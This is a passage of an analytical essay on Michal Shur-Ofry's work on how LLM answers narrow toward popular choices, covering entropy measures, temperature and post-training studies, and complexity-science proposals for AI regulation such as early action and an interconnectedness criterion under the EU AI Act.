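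### Too many answers, or false balance

Someone who wants a dinner recipe may not want five, and a warning on every reply would soon be as easy to ignore as a cookie notice. The principle partly allows for this, because alerting users that alternatives exist can be enough. A short mention of the vegetable patty would take a few seconds to read. Shur-Ofry does not work out how many alternatives are enough, or how a regulator would check.

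False balance is a more serious danger. A chatbot would mislead its users if it offered Holocaust denial as another "narrative" or presented a settled scientific fact as a matter of taste. Shur-Ofry excludes both cases by limiting her proposal to questions with several reasonable answers. The duty of integrity that she and Pessach proposed in 2020 would also bar museums from using virtual witnesses to promote denial. In her 2025 essay, Shur-Ofry likewise treats accurate facts as the foundation of collective memory and says that different groups may give those facts different meanings.

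The distinction is harder to apply when people disagree about which questions are settled. Turkey's government, for example, rejects the word "genocide" for the mass killing of Armenians that began in 1915, while most genocide scholars use it. A government's objection does not make the historical evidence weak, but a developer who must show users "several narratives" could come under pressure to include that government's account. Somebody must first decide whether the question is open. If the developer decides, users are again relying on a judgement they cannot see. If a regulator decides, the state gains some control over how its citizens remember the past.

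## Measuring output diversity and applying complexity science to AI governance

The ChatGPT trials of 2022–23 covered only one model. *Growing a Tail* (2024), by Shur-Ofry, Bar Horowitz-Amsalem, Adir Rahamim and Yonatan Belinkov, compared eight models with people and tested simple ways of making the models' answers more varied. Horowitz-Amsalem is from the Hebrew University's law faculty, and Rahamim and Belinkov are computer scientists at the Technion in Haifa. The team has revised the paper since first posting it.

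### Eight models and three questions

The researchers asked each model for three influential people of the nineteenth century, three good television series and three cities worth visiting. They asked each question ten times, which gave about 30 answers per model and question. They used the ordinary chat pages for GPT-4 and Gemini. For the other six models, including GPT-3.5 and two early versions of Claude, they used APIs that let them set the temperature, starting at a low 0.3. For comparison, they put the same questions to people on X, asked them not to use LLMs or search engines, and counted the first ten replies.

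Their main measure was entropy, which is higher when the answers spread more evenly over more items. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over all the items, where p is each item's share of the answers. If a model's 30 answers were Darwin, Lincoln and Marx, ten times each, every name would have a third of the answers, and the entropy would be log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Thirty different names would give log₂ 30, or about 4.91 bits, the highest possible value for 30 answers.

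The models' answers had an average entropy of between 2.1 and 2.9 bits, making them about as varied as four to seven equally common answers. The replies on X had 4.6 to 4.7 bits, equivalent to 24 to 26 equally common answers. The true gap is slightly wider because the researchers' formula gave a little weight to answers a model never produced, which mostly raised the low scores.

The table shows how many different answers the six models with an adjustable temperature gave. The averages are out of about 30 answers and the pooled totals are out of about 180. The diversity prompt was the sentence "Answer from diverse perspectives", placed after the question.

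| Setting | Historical figures, average model | Historical figures, six models pooled | Cities, average model | Cities, six models pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.3 | 4.3 | 10 | 5.2 | 14 |
| Temperature 0.3 and diversity prompt | 6.7 | 21 | 7.0 | 21 |
| Temperature 1 | 7.8 | 19 | 9.8 | 30 |
| Temperature 1 and diversity prompt | 13.3 | 37 | 13.6 | 41 |
| Ten people on X | 25 | – | 27 | – |

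Temperature changes the gaps between a model's probabilities. Suppose a model gives Darwin a 50% chance, Lincoln 30% and Marx 20%. At a temperature of 1, it picks them at those rates. At 0.3, the chances become about 81%, 15% and 4%, because the formula raises each probability to the power of 1/0.3 and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The researchers' own setting therefore caused some of the narrowness at the start. It cannot explain all of it, since GPT-4 and Gemini averaged only five different historical figures at whatever temperature their companies had chosen.

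Pooling the models' answers added little diversity by itself because most of the answers named the same people. Combining pooling with the higher temperature and the prompt produced 37 historical figures and 66 television series. Both totals exceed the 25 that people on X gave, but they come from six times as many answers. Even with that advantage, the pooled answers had higher entropy than the human ones only for television series.

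Longer lists were not always more international. Series from outside the United States, Canada and Britain averaged no more than 3% of the answers under any setting. Among the historical figures, the share of women rose from 17% to 30% with both changes, but the share of people from outside the West rose only from 9% to 12%. This seriously limits a remedy meant to protect cultural diversity, because a user could see many more series and still almost none in another language.

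More randomness can also make a model incoherent. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) cites research in which higher temperatures added more incoherence than novelty. In *Growing a Tail*, errors such as placing Shakespeare in the nineteenth century never averaged more than 3% of answers, but a list of three names is too short to show much incoherence.

The human sample is the weakest part of the study. It includes only the first ten people to reply to each question, and they could read one another's answers, so they may have copied or avoided earlier ones. The researchers checked a few later replies and found that seven of the nine historical figures named there were new, so a larger sample would probably have had an even longer tail. All the model answers date from July 2023 to February 2024.

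### Why the tail disappears

Shur-Ofry and colleagues expected narrow answers because LLMs rely on statistical frequencies. But frequency alone would not eliminate the less common answers. If Simón Bolívar accounted for one in fifty mentions of nineteenth-century figures, a model that chose names in proportion to mentions would name him in about one in fifty answers. Something else must make LLMs choose popular names more often than their share of mentions.

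In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) tested the frequency explanation by asking 105 models, some as recent as GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, for one-word answers in 96 categories. Oak made up 95% of the trees and carrot 92% of the vegetables. On average, the most common answer in a category made up 63% of the total. It would have made up 12% if the models had picked among the same answers in proportion to each word's frequency in ordinary text. "Potato" is a more frequent word than "carrot", but it came up four times in 828 answers.

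This rules out the simplest version of the explanation. However, a model predicts which words are likely in context, and "oak" may follow a request for a tree more often than its general frequency suggests. Shur-Ofry's example, that *The Sopranos* often appears near the words "best television series", is also about context.

Base models help separate the causes. A base model has only learned to continue text. Developers then turn it into a chatbot through post-training, which usually starts with fine-tuning on example answers and continues with rewards for good or preferred ones. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, asked base models to complete a metaphor about time. With a plain prompt, Llama 3.1 compared time to anything from a rubber band to a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before the prompt, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river.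 They also fine-tuned the model on a small set of examples, one of which compared time to a sandwich, but the model did not pick up that comparison. It picked up such implausible comparisons only when the set included five to seven copies.

So the base model was already more likely to give some answers than others, at least for the five topics in the experiment. Parikh similarly found that, among the most popular answers in each category, base models already ranked the overall favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, against 17% by chance.

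Post-training concentrates a model's answers much more heavily on the most common ones. In Olmo 3.1, a family of open models, the average entropy of the one-word answers fell from 3.19 bits in the base model to 1.35 after fine-tuning and 1.09 at the end of post-training. Part of the first drop comes from the model learning to answer the question.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared versions of a related model that had the same base but different post-training. Two fine-tuned versions kept 38% and 34% of the base model's variety in meaning, while versions that skipped fine-tuning and learned only from rewards kept 93%. However, an AI judge preferred the fine-tuned versions' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, and the reward-only versions' stories in only about half. On tasks with a correct answer, some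 of the lost variety consisted of mistakes.

The people who rate answers during post-training may add to the effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that raters favour answers the base model already considered likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Shur-Ofry's work on hits describes a similar preference for the familiar. The paper also describes models whose outputs are too varied for certain tasks, so narrowing is not inevitable.

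Prediction therefore seems to determine which answers are most common, and post-training and sampling settings remove many of the others. Training models on more languages and cultures, as Shur-Ofry suggests, may not be enough if post-training then removes the rarer answers.

### Newer models and disputed evidence

Parikh also had a better human comparison, from tests around 2004 in which American students listed examples of a category. Across 20 categories, the most common answer made up an average of 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first responses. The tasks were not identical, since the students were listing as many examples as they could. When asked for a country, 66% of the students named the United States. Contrary to the expectation that models favour the English-speaking world, the models named it only twice in 820 answers and divided most of the rest among countries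 such as Japan, France and Canada.

It is less clear whether the problem is growing. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On a test of naming unusual uses for everyday objects, the average distance in meaning between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40, where 0 means no measurable difference. On a broader set of prompts, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32. Parikh, who counted matching words, found that GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional over successive releases, while several recent Claude models became less so. There was no clear overall trend among models of comparable size.

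In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argued that distances in meaning are hard to interpret. They examined an influential 2025 paper by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, who had asked 25 models for metaphors involving time and reported two main clusters, rivers and weavers. Across a wider set of prompts, Jiang's team treated a similarity score above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs expressing different ideas also scored above 0.8, because two answers to the same question share a topic and usually a format. Jiang's pairs still scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so part of the effect remained.

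When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80% of the answers mentioned a river, and the rest formed a long tail of rarer comparisons. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so these answers alone can't show whether models' answers are less varied than people's. *Growing a Tail* and the census are less open to this criticism because they count matching answers and include human comparisons, though imperfect ones.

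In *Growing a Tail*, Shur-Ofry and her co-authors recommend that developers offer temperature and diversity prompts as simple settings, but acknowledge that their experiments do not establish harm to democracy or culture. Results from newer models cast doubt on both settings. When Parikh requested the lowest temperature, 47 of the 105 models gave equally varied answers, so the setting apparently had no effect on those models as served. The 47 included every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards.

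Even a working temperature control may be too weak to make a model's output diverse. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports cases where a model should have chosen evenly, but its most likely option was more than a million times likelier than another. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 reduces that ratio to its square root, which is still more than a thousand.

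Prompts change the answers more reliably, but often replace one common answer with another. In an earlier round of the census with 44 models, asking for "an unusual fruit" instead of "a fruit" raised the number of different fruits from four to twelve, but durian made up 44% of the answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that requests for originality made the most common idea less dominant without significantly increasing the number of ideas. A better version of multiplicity might be to ask the model for several answers at once, so that the user also sees the less likely ones.

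### Early action under uncertainty

Shur-Ofry has also used complexity science to study how failures spread from AI to other systems. She published *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) in the journal *Patterns* with the legal scholar Noam Kolt and the mathematician Reuven Cohen. They find that AI has five features of complex systems.

- Nonlinear growth: the computing power used to train models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024.
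- Emergence: developers can predict how a model's average error will fall as they add computing power, but not which new abilities it will gain.
- Feedback loops: an algorithm's house price forecasts can influence the prices on which it bases its next forecasts.
- Cascades: a defect in one model can spread to every product built on it.
- Catastrophic failure: an AI system that controls a water supply could fail and cut off cooling to the data centres that run AI.

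The growth in computing power is weak evidence of complexity, since companies chose to buy it. Feedback and cascades matter more for regulation. Kolt and colleagues expect conventional regulators to act too late, because good evidence of harm may appear only after the harm has spread. Human reviewers may be too slow to check systems in widespread use, and detailed rules cannot cover every new ability in advance.

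They criticise the EU's AI Act for defining systemic risk through "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects", which can leave out unpredictable cascades. The criticism is slightly unfair, because the Act's full definition also refers to effects that can spread "at scale across the value chain", though it does not mention feedback between systems.

Kolt and colleagues want regulators to act early and at scale, adapt as they learn, and accept incomplete evidence when a risk could spread quickly. One of their examples is a flaw in a widely used automated stock-trading tool. Testers trying to make the tool fail might report, halfway through their work, that a certain kind of news makes it sell everything. Under Kolt and colleagues' approach, a regulator could limit the tool's trades immediately, whereas a conventional regulator might wait for the final report. Thousands of firms might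 use the tool, so software would have to monitor them and enforce the limit. The regulator would tighten or lift the limit when the final results arrived.

The case for regulating early depends on how fast losses grow compared with the cost of regulation. If losses double every day, a ten-day delay makes them about a thousand times larger, while keeping a trading limit for ten days costs only about ten times as much as keeping it for one. Kolt and colleagues use this reasoning to defend the precautionary principle, which allows regulation before anyone has proved harm, against the objection that it sacrifices too many benefits. Shur-Ofry had made a similar argument about early lockdowns.

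The analogy with an epidemic is incomplete. Daily case counts can show that infections are doubling, but an interim test result gives little indication of how fast a software failure would spread. A company may also be able to fix a faulty online tool for all its users overnight, which nobody can do with a virus, but it cannot fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded. A regulator would need to know which situation it faced before acting on the calculations.

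Kolt and colleagues leave the thresholds themselves to future work. They also see advantages in broad standards that do not specify what evidence should trigger action. Such standards fit their call for adaptable rules but are hard to reconcile with their call for thresholds, because a regulator without a stated trigger can always find a reason to wait. Flexible rules are also easier to abolish. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of their examples of an adaptable framework, the US executive order on AI of October 2023.

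### Connected systems and a proposed risk criterion

Shur-Ofry had made a more specific proposal in her 2024 essay *A Networks-of-Networks Perspective on AI Policy*, which draws on research into networks that depend on each other. In Italy's September 2003 blackout, for example, the power failure cut off internet connections, which disabled a control system for the grid and made the power failure worse. The damage reached railways, hospitals and banks.

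The AI Act imposes stricter duties on AI uses it classes as high risk, such as certain uses in education or employment. Shur-Ofry argues that this overlooks how systems connect. A general chatbot built into search engines and email could spread errors into many other systems, including medical ones, while a tool on a closed network could do less damage outside it. She proposes adding interconnectedness to the Article 7 criteria that the European Commission must consider when it extends the high-risk list.

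This rule is usable because it identifies something a regulator might otherwise leave out of the assessment, but she does not explain how to measure it. Counting connections would treat a chatbot that drafts emails for a person to check the same as an agent that sends payments by itself. The Italian comparison fits the agent much better, since the failures there passed from one machine to another with little chance for anyone to stop them. Instead of counting connections, a regulator could ask which other systems would fail or act wrongly before a person could intervene.

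Elsewhere in the essay, Shur-Ofry recommends flexible procedures for responding to new dependencies, but does not say how quickly regulators should act or on what evidence. She also warns that when a market depends on a few models, those models become hubs whose failure could damage many systems. Competition policy could therefore reduce this risk as well as expose people to different answers.

More companies would reduce that danger only if their models failed in different ways. Kolt and colleagues note that an attack that works on one model can also work on others with a similar design. Parikh found that different companies' models chose the same tree, tool and flower. This is a reason to test for shared faults before treating a second supplier as a backup, though it does not prove that the models share dangerous ones.
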